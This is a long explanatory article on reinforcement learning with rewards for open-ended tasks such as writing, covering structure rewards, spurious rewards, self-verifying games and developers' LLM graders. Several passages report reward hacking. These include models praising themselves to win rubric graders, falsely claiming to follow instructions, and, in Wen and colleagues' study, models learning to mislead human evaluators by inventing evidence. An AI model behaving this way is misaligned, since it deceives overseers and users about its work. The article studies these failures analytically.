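C measures how often two neighbours of a point are also neighbours of each other. L is the average number of lines on the shortest route between two points. Wang, Li and colleagues chose these quantities because earlier studies found that accurate reasoning tends to have tight local clusters and short routes across the whole map.

Reasoning that plans, calculates and then checks forms a chain of three points. The two ends have no line between them, so C is 0. L is (1 + 1 + 2)/3, or 1.33, and the reward is 0.43. If the policy goes back to planning after the check, the chain closes into a triangle. C and L both become 1, and the reward rises to its maximum of 1. The reward doesn't depend on how good the plan, the calculation or the check was.

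The structure of the reasoning seems to carry information about correctness, at least in mathematics. Wang, Li and colleagues sampled 256 responses from the untrained model for each of 30 AIME problems. A random response was right 23% of the time, while the one with the highest structure reward was right 50% of the time. This was the best possible result because the model never solved the other half of the problems. They also checked for one simple way to cheat, connecting every group to every other, and found it in only 0.14% of responses after training.

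For open-ended requests, they trained Qwen3-4B on prompts that included creative writing, planning and advice. Under PPO, its score on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users, rose from 29.9 to 40.3. Its creative writing score rose from 51.0 to 57.1, much less than its coding score, which rose from 14.7 to 30.1. Responses became 14% shorter, so a judge's preference for long answers can't explain the improvement.

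WildBench relies on a language model as judge, and the size of the gain depends heavily on which one.

| Judge | Gain under PPO | Gain under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.4 | 1.8 |

All three judges preferred the trained models to the original. Their agreement is stronger evidence than it would be after training with a judge, because the policy had no chance to learn any judge's preferences. Judges may use the scale differently, so GPT-4o's larger figures don't show that its preference was twice as strong. Each result also comes from a single run, and no people compared the responses.

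SARL assumes that well-organised reasoning leads to good responses on any task. It needs no reference text or answer key, only reasoning long enough to have a structure. It is mainly relevant to open-ended tasks. On the award question, it could reward an argument for Schmidhuber just for being well organised.

### Gains from random rewards

In the comparison on mathematics, four very different rewards produced nearly the same improvement. This may be because each reward contains useful information, or because Qwen models improve under almost any reward.

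Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the second possibility in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and by 24.1 points with rewards for wrong answers, compared with 27.1 points with majority-vote rewards and 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers. The spurious rewards often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models.

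Random rewards can't teach a model any mathematics. The researchers suggest that training brought out the model's existing habit of writing computer code as part of its reasoning. The share of responses containing code rose from 65% to more than 90%. They attribute the effect of random rewards to the clipping in GRPO's updates, which can favour behaviour that is already common even when the rewards favour no behaviour on average.

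So a gain on a Qwen model doesn't show that a reward measures anything useful. Researchers also need to try a random reward or a different family of models. Wang, Li and colleagues did not report a random-reward run, but they tested SARL on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Its average mathematics score rose from 18.7% to 20.7%, compared with 23.3% after training with correct answers. On MATH500, SARL raised the score by only 0.3 points, compared with 5.7 for training with correct answers. The WildBench gain was also smaller than on Qwen3-4B, at 2.3 points rather than 9.1. A model may still learn something from the structure reward, but much of SARL's success on Qwen probably depends on the Qwen model itself.

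Yu and colleagues' reference reward looks more solid by this test. It raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average over seven benchmarks from 35.6% to 42.3%, while a rule-based verifier raised it to 38.5%. It also worked on a small Gemma model. That makes sense, because the reference answer provides information that a random reward lacks.

*Spurious Rewards* is about mathematics, and nobody has shown that random rewards improve stories. The paper therefore weakens the claims about reasoning more directly than the claims about writing.

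### Hiding a known fact in a game

Even for a poem, a program can create a question with a correct answer and make that answer depend on the writing. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, call this reinforcement learning with self-verifiable rewards. Their team, from Duke University, Adobe and elsewhere, based its version on the party game *Who Is the Spy?*

Five copies of the policy play each round. Four, the civilians, receive the full writing prompt, and the fifth, the spy, receives a damaged version. All five write a short story, then read the others' stories and vote for the player they think is the spy. The program chose the spy, so it can check every vote. A voter earns 1 for a correct vote and 0 otherwise.

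The writers' rewards depend on the votes they receive:

spy's reward = −β × (spy's votes − civilians' average)

civilian's reward = (β/4) × (spy's votes − civilians' average) − λ × (own votes − civilians' average)

The constants β and λ set the strength of the two kinds of competition. Suppose both constants equal 1, and the spy receives three votes while one of the four civilians receives two. The civilians average 0.5 votes, so the spy gets −2.5. The civilian with two votes gets 0.625 − 1.5, or −0.875, and the other three each get 0.625 + 0.5, or +1.125. The five rewards add up to zero.

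Training then subtracts each role's usual reward, because the spy has a harder job, and alternates between improving the voters and improving the writers. A mathematics version of the game raised Qwen3-4B's average on seven reasoning benchmarks from 41.4% to 50.4%, but without the role adjustment, training lowered it to 37.5%. Training voters and writers together lowered the model's MATH-500 score from 68.2% to 53.1%. At least for this model and method, then, not every reward improves performance.

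The results on writing are strong. The table shows how often readers preferred the trained Qwen3-4B's stories and other pieces to the untrained model's on two collections of writing tasks.

| Reader | WritingPrompts | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 75.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.8% | 81.4% |
| Doctoral students | 80.0% | 85.0% |

Ten students ranked responses to 400 prompts without knowing which model had written them. Only one student read the responses to each prompt, so the study didn't measure how much readers agree, but the preference is too large to come from a few odd choices. The researchers also trained a model with GPT-4o grading its stories against rubrics. The two models' stories were about even, with the game-trained model winning 48.9% of comparisons on WritingPrompts and 48.2% on WritingBench. The rubric grading cost about $900.

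### Why should winning make the prose better?

The researchers argue that a story written from incomplete information will contain weaknesses that voters notice, so each player has to write as well as possible to avoid suspicion. This explains why players would learn to follow the prompt, but not fully why they would learn to write well. A dull story that mentions every detail of the prompt is convincing evidence that its writer saw the prompt, while an original one may look suspicious.

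The instructions to the voters fill part of this gap by listing signs of a spy, including shallow meaning, weak storytelling and low creativity. In effect, the policy judges the stories against a short rubric. The program can verify whether a vote identified the spy, but not whether a suspected civilian's story was poor, and the paper's pseudocode labels the writers' rewards as non-verifiable. The method replaces the outside judge with a copy of the policy, which is trained as a judge against the known identity of the spy.

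The reward is tied to information about the prompt, however. A voter who rejects a civilian's dull story loses the reward, so voters should gradually learn to ignore dullness unless it helps identify the spy. If that happened, the stories should have improved most in consistency. But the students preferred the trained model's WritingPrompts stories in only 64.5% of comparisons for consistency, compared with 82.5% for emotion and 80.0% for novelty. Perhaps the list of weaknesses influenced the votes more than the hidden identity did. The instructions to the writers also ask for subtext, fresh imagery and a turning point, so the policy may have learned to write that way by default. Training without those instructions would help separate these explanations, but the paper reports no such run for stories.

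As a different check, Wang, Shi and colleagues compared votes with GPT-4o's quality rankings in 100 games. Stories that received more votes tended to rank lower. However, this would happen even if voters cared only about the prompt, because the spy writes with less information and attracts more votes. A better test would compare votes and quality among civilians only.

It is also unclear how much of the prompt the spy sees. The paper describes hiding 20% of it, but according to its printed instructions to players, the spy sees none of it. If the spy sees no prompt, voters might only need to spot the off-topic story.

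The game is designed for open-ended tasks and doesn't solve the problem of unknown answers. The program has a record of who the spy is because it assigned the role, but it has no such record of who won the 2010 award. If all five players name Schmidhuber, that answer won't make any of them look suspicious.

A method called DuPO comes closer to handling such questions. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, it rewards answers that help reconstruct a missing part of the question. For example, if a policy answers 42 to 17 + 25, a program can hide the 25 and check whether the policy recovers it from 17 and 42, so the trainers don't need to know the sum. With the award question, the program could hide the year, but a policy that has wrongly learned that Schmidhuber won in 2010 would recover the right year from the wrong name.

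## How do developers train on such tasks now?

Most of the experiments with reference texts, majority votes and games used models with fewer than ten billion parameters. Companies that release much larger models have mainly chosen a simpler substitute for a verifier, a language model that grades the responses. Four Chinese developers, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI, StepFun and DeepSeek, describe this method in their technical reports, and Moonshot and Zhipu explicitly include writing among the tasks.

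These companies therefore regularly use open-ended tasks in reinforcement learning. It is less clear whether the runs have become longer, because Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek don't state how many steps they now train on such tasks.

### Kimi K2 as its own critic

Moonshot's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) gives the fullest account of such training. K2 has about a trillion parameters and responds without long reasoning. Moonshot trained it with verifiers on mathematics, logic and code. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 judged its own responses, a method Moonshot calls the self-critique rubric reward.

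Moonshot first gave K2 an initial ability to judge responses by including collections of human or model preferences, some public and some Moonshot's own, in supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, K2 then served as both actor and critic. As the actor, it wrote several responses to a prompt, such as the request for a poem about tentacles, and as the critic, it compared them in pairs and ranked them.

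The critic follows written criteria. Three core rubrics cover clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and a grounded tone without flattery. Two further rules, which Moonshot added to prevent reward hacking, forbid responses from opening with a compliment to the user or explaining why they are good. Human annotators also write rubrics for particular kinds of request. The critic uses all of these to choose between two responses, not to compute a score from a weighted checklist. It can weigh them against its own judgment, except where a rubric is mandatory.

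The rule against self-justification is meant to prevent the kind of self-praise that received full marks in Wang and colleagues' rubric experiments. Moonshot runs a separate check on responses to detailed instructions, looking for false claims that the instructions were followed.

The update differs from GRPO's. For each response, training lowers the quantity

loss = (r − r̄ − τ × log(new probability / old probability))²

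Here r is the response's reward, r̄ is the average reward for that prompt, and τ is a constant. If a poem's reward is 0.5 above average and τ is 1, its loss reaches zero when the poem becomes e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as probable as before. Making it more probable than that raises the loss again. This limits how far each round of updates moves the policy, but the old probability comes from the policy that generated the latest batch, so the limit doesn't keep the policy close to its starting point over many rounds.

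Like Dr. GRPO, this formula doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so small differences in quality should have only a small effect on training. Whether they do depends on how Moonshot turns a ranking into rewards, which it doesn't explain in the report. If the reward is the share of comparisons that a poem wins, four ranked poems would get 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, whether they were very different or nearly identical. Unless the critic can declare ties, noise in the ranking of nearly identical poems would again affect training as much as real differences in quality.

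### Keeping the critic accurate

During the same run, K2 also attempts problems that have a verifier, and Moonshot uses these attempts to keep training the critic. The report doesn't give the exact training target. In the simplest version, K2 would write two solutions to the problem about b-eautiful numbers, the verifier would mark only one correct, and training would make the critic more likely to prefer that one.

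The aim, according to the Kimi team's announcement of the model, is to improve the critic's accuracy on the latest policy. This should have the same benefit as retraining a reward model partway through a run, and Moonshot doesn't need people to label new pairs.

But the new labels come only from checkable tasks. Learning to spot a wrong integer may teach the critic to read closely, which could help it notice that a poem ignores half of the prompt. It's harder to see how this training would help the critic recognize a cliched image in a poem. Moonshot's researchers write that gains on verifiable tasks improve the critic's judgment on tasks without explicit rewards, but they report no measurement of this. A simple test would measure how often the critic and human readers prefer the same poem, before and after the updates.

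Self-critique does not help with the award question if K2 has wrongly learned that Schmidhuber won, because the actor and the critic are likely to make the same mistake. Moonshot also trained a judge to find sentences containing factual claims that the supplied text does not support. That judge could catch the wrong name if the conversation included a list of winners.

Moonshot's researchers acknowledge that their rubrics may favour responses that sound confident even when the subject is ambiguous, a weakness that matters more for such questions. This is because the rubrics reward a single, decisive answer when a user asks for a recommendation or an explanation, and penalise disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong". (The two rules printed in the report contain no such penalty, so the critic's actual instructions may have been stricter.) As a result, K2 may overstate its certainty.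 Kalai and colleagues criticised the same incentive in benchmarks, but here it is part of the training reward.

K2 answered 31.0% of SimpleQA questions correctly. As with R1, this score comes without an error rate, so it doesn't show whether the rubrics made K2 guess more.

### What else held K2 in place

In addition to using the critic, Moonshot added hand-picked examples to the reinforcement learning objective, so that K2 kept imitating good responses while it learned from rewards. Moonshot did this to keep K2 from forgetting valuable data and overfitting to the training tasks. K2's reinforcement learning stage therefore still used supervised data, which was DeepSeek's first workaround.

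Moonshot also set a token budget for each type of task. It cut off and penalized responses that exceeded the budget, which limits how much K2 could raise the judge's score by writing longer answers. For creative writing and difficult reasoning, Moonshot started with a high sampling temperature so that K2 would try varied approaches, then lowered it as training went on. DeepSeek had kept the temperature fairly low throughout R1's last stage.

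The finished model did very well on writing. The table shows win rates on the two parts of Arena-Hard v2.0, where a language model picks the winners. All the models answered without extended reasoning.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 85.0% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.8% | 48.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 68.5% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.5% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 59.8% | 39.9% |
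| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 59.3% | 39.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.6% | 51.6% |

K2 led in creative writing, while Claude Opus 4 won more often on hard prompts. On 17 July 2025, after more than 3,000 blind votes from people on all kinds of requests, K2 ranked fifth on Chatbot Arena and first among open models.

The self-critique method is well documented, but these results don't isolate the effect of its reward. Moonshot reports no version of K2 trained without it, so the writing scores could be due as much to pretraining or to the supervised examples.

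Moonshot has since extended such graders to coding agents, search agents and agents that produce finished items such as documents or web pages, according to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026). For these agents, the grader's score supplements a verified reward. The grader can, for example, mark down a web page that passes its tests but looks ugly. To prevent reward hacking, Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics suited to different tasks, so that training doesn't fit the policy to a single set of preferences.

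In its account of reinforcement learning, the K2.5 report doesn't mention whether the graders still learn from checkable tasks. Its main results cover reasoning, code, agents, images, video and computer use, but include no creative-writing benchmark. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) still lists general tasks among the areas that Moonshot trains by reinforcement learning.

### Several graders at once

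Zhipu AI combines graders with different weaknesses. Its earlier report, *GLM-4.5* (2025), describes a reward model trained on human preferences, along with feedback from rules and other models. In a training run on instruction following, the score on a separate benchmark of that skill rose with the reward. DeepSeek's chart for R1 had no such check. But instruction following can be partly checked, so the GLM-4.5 result provides little evidence about tasks such as writing poems.

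*GLM-5* (2026) describes a training stage called General RL, which covers writing, role-playing, translation and both subjective and objective questions. Zhipu's researchers treat correctness as a precondition, since a polished response with a factual error can still mislead the user. They then try to make the responses more empathetic and natural, and finally to improve quality on each type of task.

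Zhipu combines three kinds of reward in this stage. Rules are precise but cover only what a program can check. Reward models give steady scores, but the policy can exploit superficial patterns in them. Language models that write out an evaluation are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more from one reading to the next. The report doesn't give the proportions in which the three are combined. Like an ensemble of reward models, the combination can't correct an error that all the graders share.

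GLM-5's most distinctive protection is its use of responses by expert human writers as anchors for style and quality. Zhipu's researchers explain that training only on models' responses leads to recognisably "model-like" text, which is often verbose and formulaic. Li and colleagues had found something similar in Olmo's stories. But *GLM-5* does not explain how training uses the human responses. The policy might imitate them directly, or the graders might use them for comparison, and the two methods would have quite different effects.

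StepFun also uses a comparison as the reward. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a reasoning grader compares each response with a fixed reference and estimates the probability that the response is better. It lowers this estimate if the response is too long. A different judge grades research reports by marking each point of a rubric as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied.

A fixed reference makes scores from different stages of training comparable, but it may become less useful as the policy improves. Once the policy beats the reference nearly every time, all the estimates approach 1, and a good response scores almost the same as a better one.

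### What DeepSeek changed after R1

DeepSeek used a model to judge open-ended responses before R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how V3 gave feedback on open-ended questions by voting, judging the same responses several times. On RewardBench, which tests how well models choose the better of two responses, six votes raised V3's average score from 87.0 to 89.6. The largest gain was in reasoning, from 84.3 to 89.2, while the score on ordinary chat stayed at 96.9.

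For R1, DeepSeek turned V3's verdicts into a separate reward model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) abandons that design.

| | R1 | V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grader for open-ended tasks | Separate reward model that outputs one number | The policy itself, guided by rubrics |
| How the grader learned to judge | 66,000 pairs of responses that V3 had compared | Reinforcement learning on its own judging, with a small set of human annotations |
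| Final training stage | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general prompts together | Distillation from more than ten specialist models |

In V4, the same network writes responses and grades them, and DeepSeek trains both skills together. This resembles Kimi K2's critic, but DeepSeek applies reinforcement learning directly to the judging. Its researchers argue that this lets the grader use the model's full reasoning ability and makes its scores "highly robust", but they give no figures alongside the claim.

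They also don't explain how the grader is rewarded. The reward most likely comes from the human annotations, since a judgment can count as correct when it agrees with a person's. If so, the whole system depends on the quality of a few human decisions. A grader that shares its weights with the writer also has the writer's blind spots. Training the two skills could even shift both in the same direction, so that the model writes text that it also grades highly.

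The final stage of training has changed too. DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, went through a mixed stage of reinforcement learning. For V4, DeepSeek trained specialists, each with supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO in its own domain. It then combined their skills in the final model through on-policy distillation, with the relevant specialist as the teacher for each task. Wang and colleagues had instead used on-policy distillation before reinforcement learning.

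*GLM-5* also ends with distillation, because training on one goal after another had worn away earlier skills. Its teachers are the final versions from the preceding stages. Where GRPO would use a reward, Zhipu uses

advantage = log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

for each token that the student wrote. If the student wrote "gold" with a probability of 25% and the teacher gives it 50%, the advantage is +0.69. If the student wrote "silver" at 40% and the teacher gives it 20%, the advantage is −0.69. One response per prompt is enough, since there is no group to compare it with. DeepSeek found this version too noisy and often unstable, so V4 learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible token.

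Distillation stops changing the student once it matches the teacher, because the advantage is then zero, whereas the score from a flawed reward model can keep rising for as long as training continues. But this protects only the last stage, so if a specialist has already learned to flatter its grader, the student will copy the flattery. DeepSeek uses mathematics and programming as examples when describing the merging, and doesn't say whether any of the teachers specialises in writing.

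*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists three limitations compared with leading closed models: narrower world knowledge, longer outputs for the same quality and weaker results on complex tasks. It does not list the lack of a reliable reward for tasks such as writing, which *DeepSeek-R1* described as an open challenge. DeepSeek may have considered that problem manageable or less urgent by then.

DeepSeek made a large advance on factual questions before any reinforcement learning. The base version of V4-Pro answered 55.2% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, a revised edition of SimpleQA, compared with 28.3% for V3.2's base model. V4-Flash, a much smaller V4 model trained on nearly as much text, scored 30.1%, so size probably explains most of the gain. Making a model larger helps with facts it didn't know, but not with questions whose answers the trainers lack.

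### Are the runs still short?

DeepSeek was unusually open about R1's training schedule, which included 400 steps with preference rewards. For Kimi K2, GLM-5 and V4, the developers describe the graders but not how long the stage lasted. They may train on open-ended tasks for thousands of steps or still stop after a few hundred.

In an experimental comparison lasting 200 steps, StepFun found that adding a component called MetaRM to the grader improved results by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark. The comparison was half as long as R1's preference phase, and too short to show whether the better grader would hold up in a long run.

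Even a published reward curve could overstate how much a model had improved at its tasks. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on another family of open models, gives results with and without penalties for a model trained to do knowledge work with tools. The training reward, which included penalties for faults such as malformed tool calls, rose from 58.9% to 80.2%. Without the penalties, the task score rose from 69.3% to 80.3%. About half of the 21-point gain in reward therefore came from avoiding penalties rather than from doing the tasks better. Developers who penalise length or self-praise in a model's writing could see the same effect, with the reward rising mainly because the model has stopped breaking the rules.

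## Is the obstacle one of principle or of practice?

In 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called reward models "just a vibe check" for what human raters seem to like. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog, he adds that nobody had yet convincingly demonstrated real reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale. Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek now train with graders, but none has reported a training run on writing that was as long as R1-Zero's. Either the graders aren't good enough yet, or something about these tasks means no grader could be good enough.

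### Can a proxy be safe to maximise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the mathematical case for a limit of principle. They compare a proxy reward with the true reward, which measures exactly what people want. The two are hackable if some change of policy, from π to π′, raises one and lowers the other:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

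A proxy reward and the true reward are an unhackable pair if changing the policy to raise its average proxy reward can never lower its average true reward.

Their main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy and every slight variation on it. Only two kinds of proxy are unhackable on such a set: those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, and those that give every policy the same reward, which are useless for training. Considering only policies that already score close to the maximum doesn't help, because those policies also contain an open set.

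An invented example with three poems shows why the condition is so strict.

| Poem | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1 |
| Fair | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Bad | 0 | 0 |

A policy that always writes the fair poem averages 0.6 in quality and 0.3 on the proxy. A policy that writes the good poem 40% of the time and the bad poem otherwise averages 0.4 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy score but lowers the quality, even though the proxy ranks the poems correctly.

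Yet full optimisation would do no harm here, because the policy that maximises the proxy always writes the good poem and is also the best policy by the true reward. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

The theorem also assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Writing a response of limited length fits this description if the state is all the text so far. However, even a trillion weights are few compared with the number of possible texts, so the policies that one network can represent need not contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues show that infinite policy sets that contain no open set only sometimes allow a useful unhackable proxy. Any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour allows such a proxy. So the theorem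 doesn't strictly settle the case of a particular language model.

A bigger problem is that the argument applies to mathematics as well as poetry. A verifier is also an imperfect proxy if it accepts even one wrong answer, or ignores clarity when users care about it. So the theorem can't explain why a long training run worked for R1-Zero while DeepSeek kept its preference phase short.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to what developers worry about. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the starting policy, and notes that optimising the proxy can break this correlation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the test, calling a proxy hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the starting policy. The three-poem proxy is not hackable by this test. Whether a real reward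 model is hackable depends on its particular errors, so a theorem about all proxies cannot settle the question.

### Whose taste should the reward follow?

Skalse and colleagues assume that a true reward exists. For a poem this is doubtful, because readers disagree.

Researchers often measure agreement between raters with κ (kappa), which is 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects such figures from earlier studies, including one in which three experts applied pass-or-fail tests to each of 48 stories. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts compared pairs of research reports.

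| What people judged | κ |
|---|---|
| Whether a narrator is unreliable | about 0.7 |
| Research reports on law and regulation | 0.50 |
| A story's structure or pacing | 0.39 |
| Research reports on the arts | 0.35 |
| A story's coherence or exposition | 0.27 |
| Manuscripts under peer review | 0.17 |

If each expert passes half of the stories, a κ of 0.39 means that two experts agree about 70% of the time, and 0.27 means about 64%. Chance alone would give 50%. Experts agree much more on whether a narrator is unreliable, which is a question about the kind of story rather than its quality.

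These figures probably understate the disagreement that matters in training. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that experts agreed less when the systems they compared were close in quality. GRPO compares responses sampled from one policy for the same prompt, which are likely to be even closer in quality.

The reward still has a target when experts disagree, though. Across all topics, two experts agreed on 71.4% of the pairs of research reports. A model trained on their preferences could exceed that figure, which the paper treats as a practical ceiling, because a grader that sides with the majority when three experts split two to one still agrees with two of them. A grader that always sided with the majority would have matched about 86% of the individual votes.

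People can also agree well when the difference in quality is large. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, asked three professional annotators to compare stories from a 4-billion-parameter model before and after training. The annotators preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. If each had chosen at random, with a 70.5% chance of picking the trained model's story, all three would have agreed on only 38% of the pairs.

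Developers can therefore aim for the average reader, but an average score doesn't show how much readers disagree. A poem that half of its readers love and the other half hate can score the same as one that leaves everybody indifferent. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) treats disagreement about creative work as structural rather than as noise in the labels, and considers how it should affect the design of automatic judges. A judge fitted to one person's taste would have a clearer target, but each person or group would need a separate reward.

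### Learning to sound right

More troublingly, training on approval may teach a model to win approval for wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using questions with known answers so that they could compare what people approved with what was correct.

In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice between two options. Thirty-five freelancers recruited on Upwork had three minutes to decide which option was right. Training with a general reward model raised their approval of the model's answers by 9.4 points but barely changed its accuracy. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted the wrong answer 46.7% of the time before training and 70.2% after. Wen and colleagues describe models that invented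 evidence or cited only the parts of the story that supported their answer.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the original study's code. The training program had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model received only the question, the options and the argument, without any of the story. Under these conditions, the policy could learn to sound correct but had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

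When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer Llama model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the reward hacking disappeared. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and the hacking did not return, so the missing text alone doesn't explain the original result. They reran only one of the three experiments, without human evaluators, and accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

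The feature they criticize makes the experiment poor evidence about ordinary training, where the model usually has the document, but a fairly good imitation of a question whose answer is unknown. If neither the policy nor the grader has the facts, the reward can only distinguish more convincing arguments from less convincing ones.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that when users stated a false belief, models trained for warmth had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the original models. The training did not use approval as its reward, so this result supports Wen and colleagues only indirectly.

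### Why imperfect verifiers still work

Verifiers make mistakes too, and training on them succeeds anyway. A short calculation shows when it should. Suppose a grader accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right one with probability b. A policy that is right with probability p then earns, on average,

reward = a + p × (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the average reward rises from 0.2 for a policy that is always wrong to 0.9 for one that is always right. Each additional right answer still raises the average reward, even though the grader errs fairly often.

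But the policy may be able to change a. Suppose it discovers a way of writing wrong answers that the grader accepts 95% of the time, while right answers still pass 90% of the time. Wrong answers then get a higher average reward than right ones. Writing style can't mislead a program that only compares two integers, because it ignores the argument before them, but it can sway a judge that reads the whole response.

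Code shows that the difference is one of degree. For their programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest of its tests, of which there were about 34 on average. They chose this reward to imitate their evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests. Approval rose by 14.3 points, but the share of programs that passed every test hardly moved. (Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of these prompts had lost part of the problem description, so the size of the effect is uncertain.)

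The reward was weak even though a program ran those tests, but developers can strengthen it by running more of them. For open-ended tasks, they can use a stronger judge, but its score still covers only what the rubric lists, and no list of extra tests would cover everything that makes a poem good.

### Is judging easier than producing?

If a model can recognise better work than it usually writes, it can supply its own reward. Motwani and colleagues define this generation-verification gap as

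gap = average quality of the response the model picks from N attempts − average quality of a single attempt

In one experiment, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B each wrote several stories for each prompt, compared them in pairs and picked a winner. GPT-5.2, which judged quality, preferred the winner to a single attempt more than half the time, even with only two stories to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for Qwen3-8B.

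A positive gap is easy to achieve, since any judge that chooses slightly better than at random has one. It doesn't show that the model could recognise a story far beyond its own ability. GPT-5.2 may also share some of the smaller models' tastes.

The training results are more persuasive. Motwani and colleagues used a frozen copy of the starting model to compare eight stories in pairs, and each story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. They began with a single criterion, such as plot coherence, and added another every 100 steps until there were 13. The newest criterion always carried half of the weight. With three in use, for example, the older two counted for a quarter each.

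They chose 100 steps because, when they trained on one criterion for longer, the stories kept improving on that criterion but their overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. When they kept introducing new criteria, quality kept rising to step 1,300, more than three times the length of R1's preference phase. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred the trained 4-billion-parameter model's stories to those of the original model.

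| Criteria | Each story scored alone | Stories compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All from the start | 57.5% | 69.6% |
| Added one at a time | 55.7% | 73.9% |

Comparing stories in pairs produced most of the improvement. Adding the criteria gradually raised the score by another four points, but changing their order alone moved it by up to seven. None of the orders tested scored below 73.9%. Adding the criteria gradually did help keep the output varied.

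The gains also grew with model size, from a 54.6% win rate at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. Each model was its own judge, so this fits the claim that graders improve along with the models they train. This is the best evidence so far that training runs for fiction don't have to be short. But the human annotators compared only the finished model with the original, so their comparisons don't show how much the last 900 steps added. Nobody has published such a run on a very large model either.

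#### A poem, a proof and a lost answer

Early in training, judging a poem is easier than writing one, because a reader can prefer a good poem to a clumsier one even if they could never have written it. This advantage shrinks as the poems get better and closer in quality, since readers disagree most about those. It may also fail when a poem does something truly new, which a judge could mistake for a flaw.

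A proof gives the judge a much larger advantage. The equation 83 × 97 = 8,051 proves that 8,051 is not prime. Checking it takes one multiplication, while finding it by dividing by each prime in turn takes 23 divisions. A program can check every step of a longer proof if the author writes it in a formal language.

A proof written in ordinary prose has to be checked by a reader, who can miss one false step among pages of sound ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined the mistakes of language models that judged other models' answers. In 14 of 20 combinations of models and formats, at least 70% of the mistakes involved accepting a wrong answer. Judges that read an argument for only one side tended to accept it if it was plausible. Judges given no argument tried to work out the answer themselves and sometimes rejected a correct one. A prose proof may therefore be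 easier to check than to find, but still too hard for a given judge to check.

On an unresolved historical question, a judge may have no advantage over the writer in finding the truth. In 1483, the twelve-year-old Edward V of England and his younger brother disappeared from the Tower of London, and historians still disagree about whether their uncle, Richard III, had them killed. A judge can check an essay's citations and notice contradictions more easily than it could write the essay, but it can't confirm the conclusion, because neither the judge nor the writer has the evidence that would settle it. Choosing the best of a hundred essays would give a better-argued one, and training on those choices would make the model more persuasive about Richard's guilt or innocence without bringing it closer to the truth. Unlike a forecast, the question has no date by which it will be answered.

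So the claim holds well for proofs and partly for poems. For the historical question, it holds only for the quality of the argument.

### Slow verdicts and tasks that nobody can repeat

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI and science, argues that even science is harder to check than it looks. In 1846, astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where Newton's laws implied that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. Astronomers also proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan did not exist. Einstein's general relativity explained the oddity in 1915. Patel points out that the reasoning looked equally good in both cases beforehand.

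Other theories took far longer to confirm. Ancient critics rejected the idea that the Earth orbits the Sun because it implied that nearby stars should appear to shift over the year, and they saw no shift. The shift is real, but nobody measured it until 1838. Patel adds that Copernicus's version of the theory predicted the planets' positions less accurately than the old Earth-centred model. A reward for accuracy in 1543 would have favoured the wrong theory. He concludes that developers can't easily train a model by reinforcement learning to make large conceptual breakthroughs.

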